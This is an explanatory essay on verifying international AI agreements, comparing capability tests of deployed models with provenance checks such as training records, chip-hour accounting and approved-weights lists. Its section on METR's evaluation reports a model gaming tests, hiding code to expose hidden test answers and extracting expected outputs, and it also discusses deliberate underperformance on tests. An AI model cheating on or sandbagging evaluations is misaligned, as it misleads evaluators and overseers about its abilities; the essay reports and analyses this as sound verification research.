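# Testing what deployed AI models can do as a way to verify international agreements

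## What capability testing is and why it has been proposed

Capability testing is a proposed way to check whether states keep to an international agreement on advanced artificial intelligence. Inspectors visit data centres that a state has opened to them, set tasks for the AI models running there and measure how well the models perform. If a model performs at the level of the world's most advanced systems (the "frontier") and the agreement does not allow that, the inspectors report it. The measurement does not depend on how the state obtained the model. The main alternative is a provenance check, in which inspectors establish where a model came from and how its makers built it.

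No known international agreement provides for capability tests by foreign inspectors. The arguments for and against such tests rest on researchers' proposals, the experience of companies and institutes that already test AI models for other purposes, and analogies with arms control.

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Developers set these weights through training, in which a large cluster of specialised chips processes enormous amounts of text and other data, usually for weeks or months, and gradually adjusts the weights. Running the finished model to produce outputs is called inference, and it requires a far smaller installation than training a frontier model does. Because the weights are stored as a file, anyone with a copy can run the model without having trained it.

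Verification is a term from arms control. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use it for whatever gives one party more confidence that another is following the rules, "typically by detecting violations". Verifying an AI agreement would probably begin with states reporting their data centres. A declared site is a data centre that a state has reported under the agreement and opened to inspection. The host is the inspected state together with the company or agency that runs the site.

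### A frontier model without a frontier training run

One rule that Scher and Thiergart examine is that no training run may use more than an agreed amount of computation. They chose it partly because the size of a run is sometimes used as a proxy for the risk from the resulting model. To check compliance, inspectors would count the chips at each site and install cameras so that none could be removed unnoticed. The site would also have to keep a record of how its chips were used and show that the unaccounted chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run.

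Suppose a state accepts all this and complies fully, but the model it runs is a foreign company's best, whose weights an intelligence service copied from the company's servers. The state's declared site holds chips in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Scher and Thiergart consider this arrangement promising because the chips cannot efficiently join a large training run but can still run a model that produces text. Inspectors who count the chips, measure the connections and read the register, which lists only inference, would find nothing wrong.

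A stolen model would take up little space. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one or two disks. A group of 128 Nvidia H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, holds about ten terabytes. A state running a stolen frontier model would not have broken any rule on training, because it would have trained nothing.

The state could also gain much of the foreign model's ability without stealing a file, by using distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Its engineers could put questions to the foreign model through its public service, record the answers, and train their own model on them together with other text. This training run may be modest. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. To use invented figures,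 a model with 100 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²³ operations, or 6% of the limit if the agreement set it at 10²⁵. It is uncertain how closely such a copy would match the original. Counting chips would not settle this, but testing the copy would give some idea.

A third route is to use better methods. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites Barnett's finding that developers worked out around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, using less computing power than eight H100 chips supply. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. With enough such improvements, a training run below the ceiling might produce a model that the ceiling's drafters had expected to require a much larger run. But many ideas that work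 in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes computing power that inspectors have a better chance of noticing.

Better security around model weights would deal with theft, but it would do much less to prevent distillation through a service that the developer sells to the public. A state negotiating an agreement also has little reason to rely entirely on security stopping every attempt at theft by its rivals. Scher and Thiergart include the protection of weights among the measures that need an early start. They also accept that international cooperation might be unnecessary for a time if the United States kept its lead through strong export controls on chips and very strong security around weights.

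### The proposal

Advocates of capability testing want agreements to set a capability limit, either in addition to a ceiling on training or instead of one. The limit would be a measured level of ability, and the agreement would forbid models above it or require approval for them. Inspectors would test models at declared sites against this limit, regardless of the models' origin.

The inspectors arrive at a declared site and ask the host which models are running. They obtain evidence that the model they will test is the one in use. They give the model the agreed tasks under conditions meant to bring out its best performance, and look for signs of deliberate underperformance. Then they compare the result with the capability limit, perhaps using a reference model, a fixed and known model that takes the same tests. If the result is above the limit, they flag it.

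A flag is grounds for further investigation, not a finding of breach, because the host may hold an approval for the model or the test itself may have gone wrong. In the example of the stolen weights, inspectors would learn from the score that a site with no frontier training run in its register was running a model of frontier ability. They could not tell from the score that the weights had been stolen, but they could ask the host to account for the model.

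Capability testing is attractive because it measures what the agreement is about. Governments worry about large training runs because of what the resulting models might be able to do, and a ceiling on computation addresses this only indirectly. However, testing requires inspectors to have access to the model. Scher and Thiergart name three main difficulties when countries evaluate each other's models: ensuring that the evaluators have the right model, keeping the process secure for both parties, and making the evaluations effective. In November 2024, they thought the science of evaluation was so young that evaluators might be unable to measure many important properties of AI systems even if the first two problems were solved.

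A high score is more reliable evidence of what a model can do than a low score. A model that completes a difficult task under controlled conditions has shown that it can do it, whereas a model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to draw it out. Testing is therefore better suited to detecting a possible violation than to confirming compliance, and it can do neither at a site that the inspectors do not know about.

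### Where the idea comes from

Scher and Thiergart's report lists three goals for verification: locating the world's AI chips, policing large training runs, and evaluating foreign models. They suggest that a country might want to test another's models to check that "AI capabilities progress is moving slowly", or to confirm a claim about a particular model. They concentrate on the training that comes before a model goes into use, and a capability limit is not their main example. But they add that later agreements may have to cover inference as well. They describe monitoring all the running copies of a model as critical to many policies, but hard to do because it requires knowing about every copy.

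Scher's 2026 paper starts from a stricter agreement, based on a draft treaty that Scher and others published in 2025. Under that treaty, states would halt work towards artificial superintelligence by controlling chips and restricting research. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop frontier research but could, for instance, still serve their existing models. Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms for verifying the research ban, from whistleblower rewards to sting operations. One of them, for organisations that have declared themselves to the verification authorities, is "Evaluating AI models to detect unexplained capability gains".

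To detect a gain in capability, inspectors need an earlier measurement of the organisation's models and a record of the work it has declared since. If the models have improved and nothing in the record accounts for it, somebody may be doing research in secret. To enforce a capability limit, inspectors need only an agreed threshold and a test that shows whether a model exceeds it. The stolen model in the example could both show an unexplained gain and exceed a limit. Either result would be a reason to investigate further. Scores can also rise because the testers have learned to prompt a model better, or because someone has improved the harness, the software that gives the model such things as tools and memory.

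Scher seems to expect little from capability testing. The catalogue ranks the mechanisms in each group by priority, based on an informal weighing of costs and benefits, and model evaluation comes eleventh of the twelve for declared organisations. AI-assisted review of the organisation's code is first and full-time resident auditors are second. However, the ranking is about catching forbidden research. Code review is a good way to find a new training method but a poor way to find a stolen model, because stealing a model requires no research. The low ranking is therefore weaker evidence against capability testing than it might appear.

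Two works that share an author are a narrow set of sources. Both are surveys of options, and Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the approaches they cover would need years of research and development before anyone could use them.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their report as an answer to how Washington and Beijing could check each other's compliance with a bilateral deal. The two governments held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during their regular trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When President Xi visited Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to meet again in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House gave much the same account but used its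 preferred term, "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was not clear which incidents would warrant using the channel.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" with China (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

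Exchanging practices requires much less than accepting inspectors. Each side explains how it tests its own models, which it can do without letting foreigners into a data centre, disclosing results, or agreeing on a level that models must not exceed. Inspection requires all three, as well as a procedure for what happens after a model is flagged. Treaties that admit inspectors specify their powers. The Chemical Weapons Convention, as Scher notes, expressly gives them the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. Bessent also spoke of models "before their release", but a government that ran a stolen model for its own purposes would never release it.

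Exchanges about testing could still be useful groundwork, since two states that measure AI capabilities in incompatible ways will struggle to write a limit that both interpret the same way. The exchanges also carry some risk, because a state that knows in detail how the other side tests is better placed to prepare a model for the test.

The Shenzhen summit of 18–19 November brought no visible progress on this point. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese readout promised greater cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control.

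Bessent announced the most specific result the day after the summit, when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The written statements released after the talks did not include this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding covers how armed forces use AI and does not limit what AI models may be able to do.

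President Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). This does not necessarily rule out a bilateral deal with reciprocal visits, but it makes an international inspection body on American soil hard to imagine under this administration.

China and the United States had confirmed 27 November for the next round of their AI dialogue, according to UDN's report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether that round took place. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and that the talks should next address what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Each country could impose such duties at home without admitting the other's inspectors.

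The United States has taken a small step in that direction. Companies that signed the administration's AI accord, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to a White House announcement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These company-hired auditors serve a different purpose from inspectors sent by a rival state. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariff cuts and the trade truce appear to be on the agenda.

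## Choosing between a provenance check and a capability test

An agreement on advanced AI can restrict how states make their models or which models they run. Inspectors can check a rule such as "No training run above 10²⁵ operations" only by finding out how a model was made. The model's history matters much less for a rule such as "No model above this level of ability at this site." An agreement might well contain both kinds of rule, but inspectors would have limited time and access, so negotiators need to know which violations each check would catch and what it would require of the host.

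Provenance checks can work from training records, from accounts of how a site used its chips, or from a list of approved weights.

### Training records and partial re-running

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a design for checking training records that later proposals have built on. A large model does not fit into one chip's memory, so during training each chip holds a piece of the weights. The chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would interrupt training at random moments and copy that piece to the host's storage. It would also compute a hash of the copy, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters the data, and keep the hash where the host cannot edit it. The timing must be random because otherwise the host could load fake weights just before each copy is made.

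Inspectors later pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the host must produce a training transcript. The transcript contains the training data in the order it was used, the settings of the run and checkpoints, which are copies of the full weights saved at intervals during training.

Re-running the whole transcript would take as much computation as the original training, so inspectors re-run a few short stretches. They load one checkpoint, train it on the recorded data for *k* steps and compare the result with the next checkpoint in the host's record. They accept the stretch if ‖*W* − *W′*‖, the distance between the host's weights *W* and their own weights *W′*, is below a small tolerance *ε*. The tolerance cannot be zero, because tiny hardware effects make even two honest runs diverge. The check would run on a small,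 isolated cluster of chips that both sides trust, so that inspectors learn whether it succeeded without seeing the data or the weights.

A host that passes this check has shown that particular weights came from a particular run. Inspectors can then work out how much computation the run used or search the training data for forbidden material. They can also run the finished model on agreed tests inside the same cluster, so the two approaches can be combined. Shavit includes limits on test performance among the rules the scheme could support. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, likewise suggests combining a review of the training plan, a proof that the host followed it and an evaluation of the resulting model.

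Inspectors could check a random sample of chips. Suppose that a host owns 100,000 Nvidia H100s, that the limit is about 10²⁵ operations, and that the host exceeds it by another 10²⁵ over a year. The excess would occupy about 314 chips, or 0.3% of the stock. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips will have saved at least one in any 30-day period. Checking one randomly chosen chip would then have about a 0.3% chance of exposing the run. For a 90% chance of catching it, inspectors would need roughly ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.003) ≈ 770 checks a year. For a world with ten million faster chips, Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors would be needed, fewer than the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. Inspectors would need to make more checks if the number of chips rose or if developers needed less computation to reach the same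 ability.

The transcript is the weak point, because a host with something to hide could write a false one. It might falsely claim that a snapshot shows the random numbers from which training started, or report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. Shavit would block the second trick by making every run start from numbers that inspectors can regenerate from a declared seed. Preventing false transcripts in general is harder, and Shavit left a secure method as an open problem. The re-running test comes from earlier research on proving who owns a model, and later papers found ways to fool it. A state would also be a tougher opponent than the model thief considered in that research, since it holds the true record and might be willing to pay for as much computation as a second training run to fake another record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*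 (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still lists detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-running among the challenges that need research.

The host also has to accept a lot of equipment and storage. Many chips already in use lack the security features the firmware requires. Others do work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell that work from training, so some chips would have to be exempt for now.

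Cryptography might remove the need for a shared cluster. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement about data without revealing the data. The paper projects that the developer's training costs would rise by 2–10% for a model the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, and that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. Existing systems of this type reach only about 13 billion weights. The design also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, and the reinforcement learning that follows initial training. Both are important at the frontier, so I would read the title's claim as applying to a simpler case.

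### Accounting for chip-hours

A transcript can show where a declared model came from, but the same site may also have done undeclared work. Baker and colleagues treat detecting that work as a separate task. One of their solutions needs no special features inside the chips. The host declares what it did with its chips, and inspectors re-run samples of the declared jobs on physically secured chips. Power meters and other sensors give a separate estimate of the total work the site did. If the declared jobs account for all of that work, none is left over for a hidden run.

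Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the host can explain all but 200,000 of them. Each chip's top speed for this sort of arithmetic is about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the chips could perform up to 7 × 10²³ operations in the unexplained time, which is 7% of a limit of 10²⁵. The same gap every month would add up to 86% of the limit in a year, and one month's gap could be just about enough for the small distillation run described earlier. Real training runs fall well short of top speed, which gives inspectors some margin.

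The host could also pad the account by declaring that a job took ten hours when efficient code would have finished it in six. To catch this, inspectors need to know how fast a given job should run on given hardware and how much power it should draw. Baker and colleagues list this as another open research problem. Their study covers only uses of thousands of chips over several months, and much of what a host might do to improve an existing model is on a smaller scale.

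Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that aggregate figures such as a model's total training computation, or a site's split between training and inference, reveal little about compliance with most rules that states might want. Cankaya would rather collect evidence that identifies every job. To collect it, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* to place network taps on every wire that carries information between the cluster and the outside world. The taps hash whatever passes through, and an auditor can later demand the original data behind any hash. The host keeps the data until then but cannot alter it undetected.

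### Lists of approved weights

With a list of approved models, inspectors can ignore most of a model's history. An authority approves a model and records a hash of its weights, and declared sites may run only models whose hashes are on the list. Inspectors need an identity check to confirm that a site runs the weights it names, but they do not need the training data. The list reveals nothing about the weights.

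Harack and colleagues think a very short declaration might be enough for a simple rule of this sort. The host would declare the model's fingerprint (such as a hash) and the specific hardware it will run on. Governments could go further and bar regulated chips from running any model with an unknown fingerprint, but this would prove nothing about chips outside the scheme. Harack and colleagues also think states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but probably could after five years of serious effort.

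A list of approved models shows that an authority approved what a site is running. Whether the approval was sensible depends on what the authority examined. The authority might require a training transcript, in which case the list extends a provenance check from the training site to every site that runs the model, or it might require test results. Cankaya suggests that a model could be added to the list by passing a standard set of evaluations, and would apply the rule to models that a developer uses only internally.

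### Five ways to end up with a forbidden model

Training records and chip-hour accounts are meant to detect a secret training run, and with frequent inspections they could expose it while it is still going on. A capability test can only be used later, once the model exists and runs somewhere inspectors can reach. If the host trains at a hidden site, none of these checks will reveal the run until the host brings the model to a declared site, where a list or a capability test could detect it.

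Shavit acknowledges that once a model exists, people can copy its weights undetectably, and leaves the spread of finished models outside the scheme. Chip-hour accounting does not catch a host running stolen weights, since the host really did use its chips for inference. In a footnote, Shavit suggests that chips could also save snapshots during inference. The stolen weights would then appear in the logs, and the host would have no matching transcript. But a host that had lawfully licensed a model or downloaded a public one would also have no transcript unless the developer supplied it.

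Checking a model against a list of approved weights would expose someone running a stolen model if that model were not on the list. But a frontier model that its owner serves to millions of customers probably would be listed, and an exact copy has the same hash. The list therefore has to include who may run each model and where. A capability test would give the stolen model a high score whether or not it was listed.

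A copy distilled from a foreign model has new weights, so it is not on the list. Its training run may be well within the ceiling, in which case chip-hour accounting gives inspectors no reason to object. The transcript would contain the foreign model's answers, but inspectors would have to recognise where they came from. A capability test would detect the copy if it had acquired enough of the original's ability to exceed the limit.

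An open model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Training such a model further, or fine-tuning it, can take so little computing power that Harack and colleagues call it nearly impossible to govern fully once weights have spread widely. They see two possible solutions. States could keep models in a small number of secured places, though it is too late to do this for models already published, or developers could build models that resist fine-tuning. Research on resisting fine-tuning is at an early stage, and success would also hinder inspectors, who sometimes fine-tune a model to bring out abilities that it does not otherwise show.

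If a host trains an approved model further, the model's hash changes and it drops off the approved list. But the host can also make the model much more capable without changing its weights. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) describes how models gain ability from repeated attempts, longer reasoning and better harnesses. In its illustrative example, an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one go might take only 10²⁴ in a model that compensates with more computation at the time of use. Such gains leave the hash unchanged, so inspectors would notice them only by testing the model together with the host's current harness, or by requiring approval for the harness as well, as Cankaya proposes.

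The table assumes that each check works as its designers intend.

| Case | Training records | Chip-hour accounting | Approved-weights list | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret training run | Yes, if inspectors sample a chip that took part | Yes, if the run leaves too many hours unexplained | Only once the model runs at a declared site | Only once the model runs at a declared site, and only above the limit |
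| Stolen weights | Only if the host must show a transcript for every model it runs | No, because the host declares its inference honestly | Yes, unless the list includes the same weights without naming who may run them | Yes, if the model is above the limit, but the score is no evidence of theft |
| Distillation | Perhaps, if inspectors can recognise the copied answers in the data | Unlikely, because the run can be small and lawful | Yes, because the copy has new weights | Yes, if the copy is good enough to exceed the limit |
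| Further training of an open model | Unlikely, because the run can be tiny and take place anywhere | Unlikely, for the same reason | Yes, because any change to the weights changes the hash | Only if the training lifts the model above the limit |
| Approved model improved after approval | Only if the host trained it further on monitored chips | Unlikely, unless the host trained it at length | Yes if the weights changed, no if only the harness did | Yes, if inspectors use the new harness and the result exceeds the limit |

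An approved-weights list and a capability test might each work in all five rows of the table. The list fails if the host improves only the harness, or if the list includes a stolen model without specifying who may run it. The test can catch only models that exceed the limit, so a stolen model just below it would pass. The table doesn't show how hard it is to make each check work against a determined state. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing models in use and found that fifteen are based on technology already in commercial service. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself and may lie about which model it is running.

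### Showing that one model descends from another

A state that suspects theft will want to compare the other side's model with its own. If the host runs an exact copy, matching hashes will show it. If the host has trained the copy further, even slightly, the hashes will not match and inspectors would have to compare the weights. Light fine-tuning usually changes most weights only a little, so two files with the same layout and nearly the same weights would be strong evidence of a common origin. For that comparison, both sides would have to bring their models to a place they trust, and the accuser may be very reluctant to put its best weights in the same building as the suspected thief. A host could also disguise a copy by rearranging its internal units, which need not change what the model does, or by training it for longer.

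Distillation is much harder to prove, because the student has its own weights and may differ from its teacher in size and design. Comparing the two models' weights would show nothing. Inspectors could instead compare the models' answers, looking for shared mistakes or turns of phrase. I doubt this alone could support an accusation between states, because models trained on similar text resemble each other, and the public internet contains plenty of AI output that a developer may have collected without meaning to copy anyone.

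The training data would be better evidence. Harack and colleagues note that a developer could keep verifiable fingerprints of everything its model produces, so that others can recognise the text later. If inspectors had the host's transcript on a trusted cluster, they could search its training data for matches. They would find verbatim copies fairly easily, but paraphrased answers would be harder to find, and Harack and colleagues concede that tracing text to a model works imperfectly once somebody has edited it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want developers to be able to prove that their data met an agreed filter without disclosing the data, which might one day allow this kind of check while revealing less of the data.

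The owner of the original model may also have logs showing that linked accounts sent huge numbers of systematic questions. But the owner is the accuser, and could present the logs selectively or misread them. At most, the logs could show that somebody collected answers. To connect those answers to a particular model, inspectors would still need the accused host's training records, and a host that had broken the rules would have strong reason to withhold or falsify them.

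### What a score leaves open

The main limit of capability testing is that it cannot show how a host obtained a model. A stolen copy and a model that its developer lawfully trained to the same level can get the same score, because the score measures only what a model does. More or harder tests would not help. If the agreement forbids theft, distillation or training above a certain size, a high score is at most a reason to ask the host how it obtained the model, and the answer has to come from provenance evidence.

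This limit hardly matters for rules on what may run and where. Suppose an agreement bars sites outside a small approved group from running models above a given capability level. A site outside the group that runs one without an exemption is in breach whether it stole the model, bought it or trained it over many years with clever methods. The inspectors' job is also easier to explain to the host government because they don't need access to training data, which companies guard closely and which may include state secrets.

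I think capability tests suit limits on use better than ceilings on training. If a state mainly fears what a rival could do with a frontier model, it should care little about where the model came from. But a state that mainly wants to slow down research needs provenance checks, because by the time a model scores above the limit, the research has already succeeded.

### The case for a list instead of a test

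Someone who accepts all of this could still object that inspectors should check models against a list of fingerprints instead of measuring ability. When inspectors measure ability, the two sides can disagree about the choice of tasks, the harness, the time allowed and whether the host held the model back. With a list, a model's fingerprint either appears or it does not, and two hostile governments can check the same hash and get the same answer. Inspectors also have no secret test questions to protect, and a host gains nothing by making an unlisted model look weak.

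This argument is strong when the list can begin with existing models. Under the draft treaty that Scher starts from, an authority could record the hashes of companies' existing models on the day the treaty takes effect, without testing any of them. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. If development were that slow, new models might be rare enough for officials to examine each one.

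If development continues, somebody has to decide which new models to add to the approved list. Cankaya suggests deciding by a set of evaluations, so capabilities would still have to be tested before a model is added. Testing might be easier at that stage, because the authority could test each model once, under good conditions, and inspectors in the field would only need to match fingerprints. But anyone who hides a model's ability during that one test would have official approval for it at every site.

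Ordinary updates are the larger problem. Developers change their models to fix security holes, correct bad behaviour, add languages or make them cheaper to run. Any change to the weights produces a new hash, even one that only stores the same numbers less precisely to save memory. A hash shows only that something has changed, so a harmless repair looks the same as a large jump in ability. A data centre that rents chips to thousands of customers would face this problem many times over, because those customers run their own modified open models. Harack and colleagues warn that a ban on unknown models may be impractical for this reason.

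An authority could approve small updates without a full review, but it would need a way to tell which updates are small. The number of changed weights is a poor guide, since a short training run can sometimes add a dangerous skill. If the host agrees to show its methods, the authority could ask for a transcript of the update and re-run part of it, which should take much less work than checking the original training. Or it could give the updated model a short capability test and require a full review only if the score had risen. Delays would also cause problems, because a host that has to wait three weeks for permission to fix a security hole will either run a vulnerable model in the meantime or break the rule.

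## Writing a capability limit that inspectors can measure

A rule against models "as capable as the frontier" would give inspectors nothing to measure. The drafters have to specify the tasks, the conditions under which a model attempts them, the scoring method and the maximum permitted score. They also need a procedure for handling mistakes found in the tasks later. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades how ready the tools for such a halt are. Ceilings on training computation and outside evaluation of models got the top grade, which means that no technical hurdle remains. Defining capability thresholds got the middle grade because making it work in practice would take significant effort. These grades are preliminary estimates, but their order is plausible, since running a test is easier than agreeing which result should have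 consequences.

### Four forms of limit

The clauses in this table are invented, and so are their numbers.

| Form | Sample clause | What inspectors measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed score | "No site may run a model that completes more than 60% of the tasks in the annex." | The model's score on an agreed set of tasks |
| Margin over a frozen reference model | "No site may run a model that beats the reference model by more than 15 percentage points." | Both models' scores on the same tasks in the same session |
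| Unexplained rise | "If a host's best model gains more than 5 points between inspections, the host must show which declared work produced the gain." | The score now, the score at the last inspection, and the training, data and software that the host has declared since |
| One dangerous ability | "No site outside the approved group may run a model that breaks into the test networks without human help in more than one attempt in ten." | The success rate in one field, such as cyber attack |

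A fixed score is the simplest limit to apply, because inspectors test one model and compare the result with a number in the treaty. If the parties set that number just above the scores of the best existing models, no state has to shut down a model. But the leading state has to stop advancing its models' capabilities while the other catches up, so the state that is behind gains most. The leader would probably ask for a lower number, with exemptions for the models it already runs.

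To apply a margin, inspectors give the same tasks to the inspected model and a reference model. The parties freeze the reference model by recording its hash and storing copies, so that nobody can improve or weaken it unnoticed. If the day's tasks are unusually easy, both models score higher, and the gap between them should change less than either score. Inspectors can therefore replace old tasks without renegotiating the limit, as long as the new ones are hard enough. If the reference model completes 90% of the tasks, for example, no other model can beat it by 15 percentage points.

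If the parties chose an American company's closed model as the reference, the company would have to hand over a copy of its weights, and China would want proof that nobody had tampered with it. An open model avoids both problems because each state can download it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its comparison of models since January 2026, the best open models scored 8 points below the best closed ones on average, so a limit 8 points above the best open model would have been roughly at the frontier. A margin of two or three points would be useless because it would be smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 158, for example, with an uncertainty interval from 155 to 166. As with a fixed score, the leading state could improve its models less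 than the state behind it before reaching the limit.

The clause on unexplained rises builds on Scher's idea of testing for secret research. It is easiest to apply during a halt, when models should hardly improve. If development continues, someone has to predict how much improvement the declared work should produce, and Scher notes that the field has no strong basis for such predictions. For models trained with similar amounts of computation, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports yearly gains of between 0.1 and 1.6 units on its capability scale, with a median of about 0.4. If inspectors allowed only the median gain, they would flag an honest developer whose models improved faster than usual, but if they allowed 1.6 units, a secret programme could improve its models at four times the typical rate without being flagged.

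This clause favours the state that is ahead when the agreement starts, because it sets no ceiling and a state catching up quickly has more to explain. It also favours large developers, which can usually attribute a gain to some declared project.

Governments may find it easier to agree to limit one dangerous ability than to limit capability in general. In Scher's example for AI research, a model's training data could contain at most 5% computer code, and its score on AI research tests would have to stay below a threshold. Inspectors would need to check the provenance of the training data to verify the first limit and test the model's capabilities to verify the second.

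Which models are over the limit depends on which ability is measured. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index in September 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. With a limit of 165, only Astra would have been over on the general index and only Fable 5.1 on software engineering. The choice also affects states differently, as a limit on cyberattack ability would least disadvantage the government with the most skilled human hackers. Such a limit would also affect defenders, who need much the same ability to find holes in their own systems.

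### One model, three results

Even if the parties agreed on the form of a limit, they would still argue about the number. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its interim submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

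METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours. The interval widened to between 13 and 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left. When METR counted cheating as success, the estimate exceeded 270 hours.

Suppose a treaty had set the limit at 24 hours. The host would count cheating as failure and report the model at less than half the limit. The other side, using the same recordings, would reply that a model able to find hidden answers is not weak, and would put it at more than eleven times the limit.

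METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Such evidence may be good enough for a public assessment, but inspectors could not use the host's own figures to settle a dispute with a rival state.

The parties would have to write the rule on cheating into the annex before the first test. Under METR's usual rule, a host would benefit from a model that cheats and gets caught. If the limit covers cyber attacks, breaking into hidden files might itself be evidence of the forbidden ability. The annex would also need the exact wording of the instructions, because METR believes that wording can affect how often a model cheats.

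The limit also has to be at a level where the test contains plenty of tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. Inspectors judging whether a model had exceeded a 24-hour limit would have to rely largely on those five tasks.

### Faulty tasks

A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks. In 2026, OpenAI and Epoch AI found serious faults in three benchmarks that developers had relied on to measure frontier models.

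SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, each with automatic tests that check a model's solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3, an OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found material faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a test that rejected correct solutions because it required a detail missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name.

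About 82 of the 500 problems are faulty. If no model could solve them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. No model, however capable, would then exceed a seemingly strict treaty limit of 85% unless it had seen the answers.

Some models had seen public test tasks or their solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning included a detail that was missing from the task but appeared in the software's release notes. OpenAI also tested one of its own models, one of Anthropic's and one of Google's, and all three could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem texts. If inspectors used public tasks, a host could answer any flagged result by claiming that its model had merely memorised the test, and inspectors would struggle to prove otherwise.

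OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review counted 200 broken tasks and a team of engineers counted 249. The difference is nearly 7% of the test, so parties that agreed to discard broken tasks might still disagree about which ones to discard. They could also disagree about whether the faults had made a model look too strong or too weak, because overly strict tests reject good solutions and tests that check too little let incomplete ones pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

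OpenAI audited tests on which its own models compete, and used its own AI agents for part of the work. There is no sign that this distorted the results, but a rival government would probably not accept corrections made this way.

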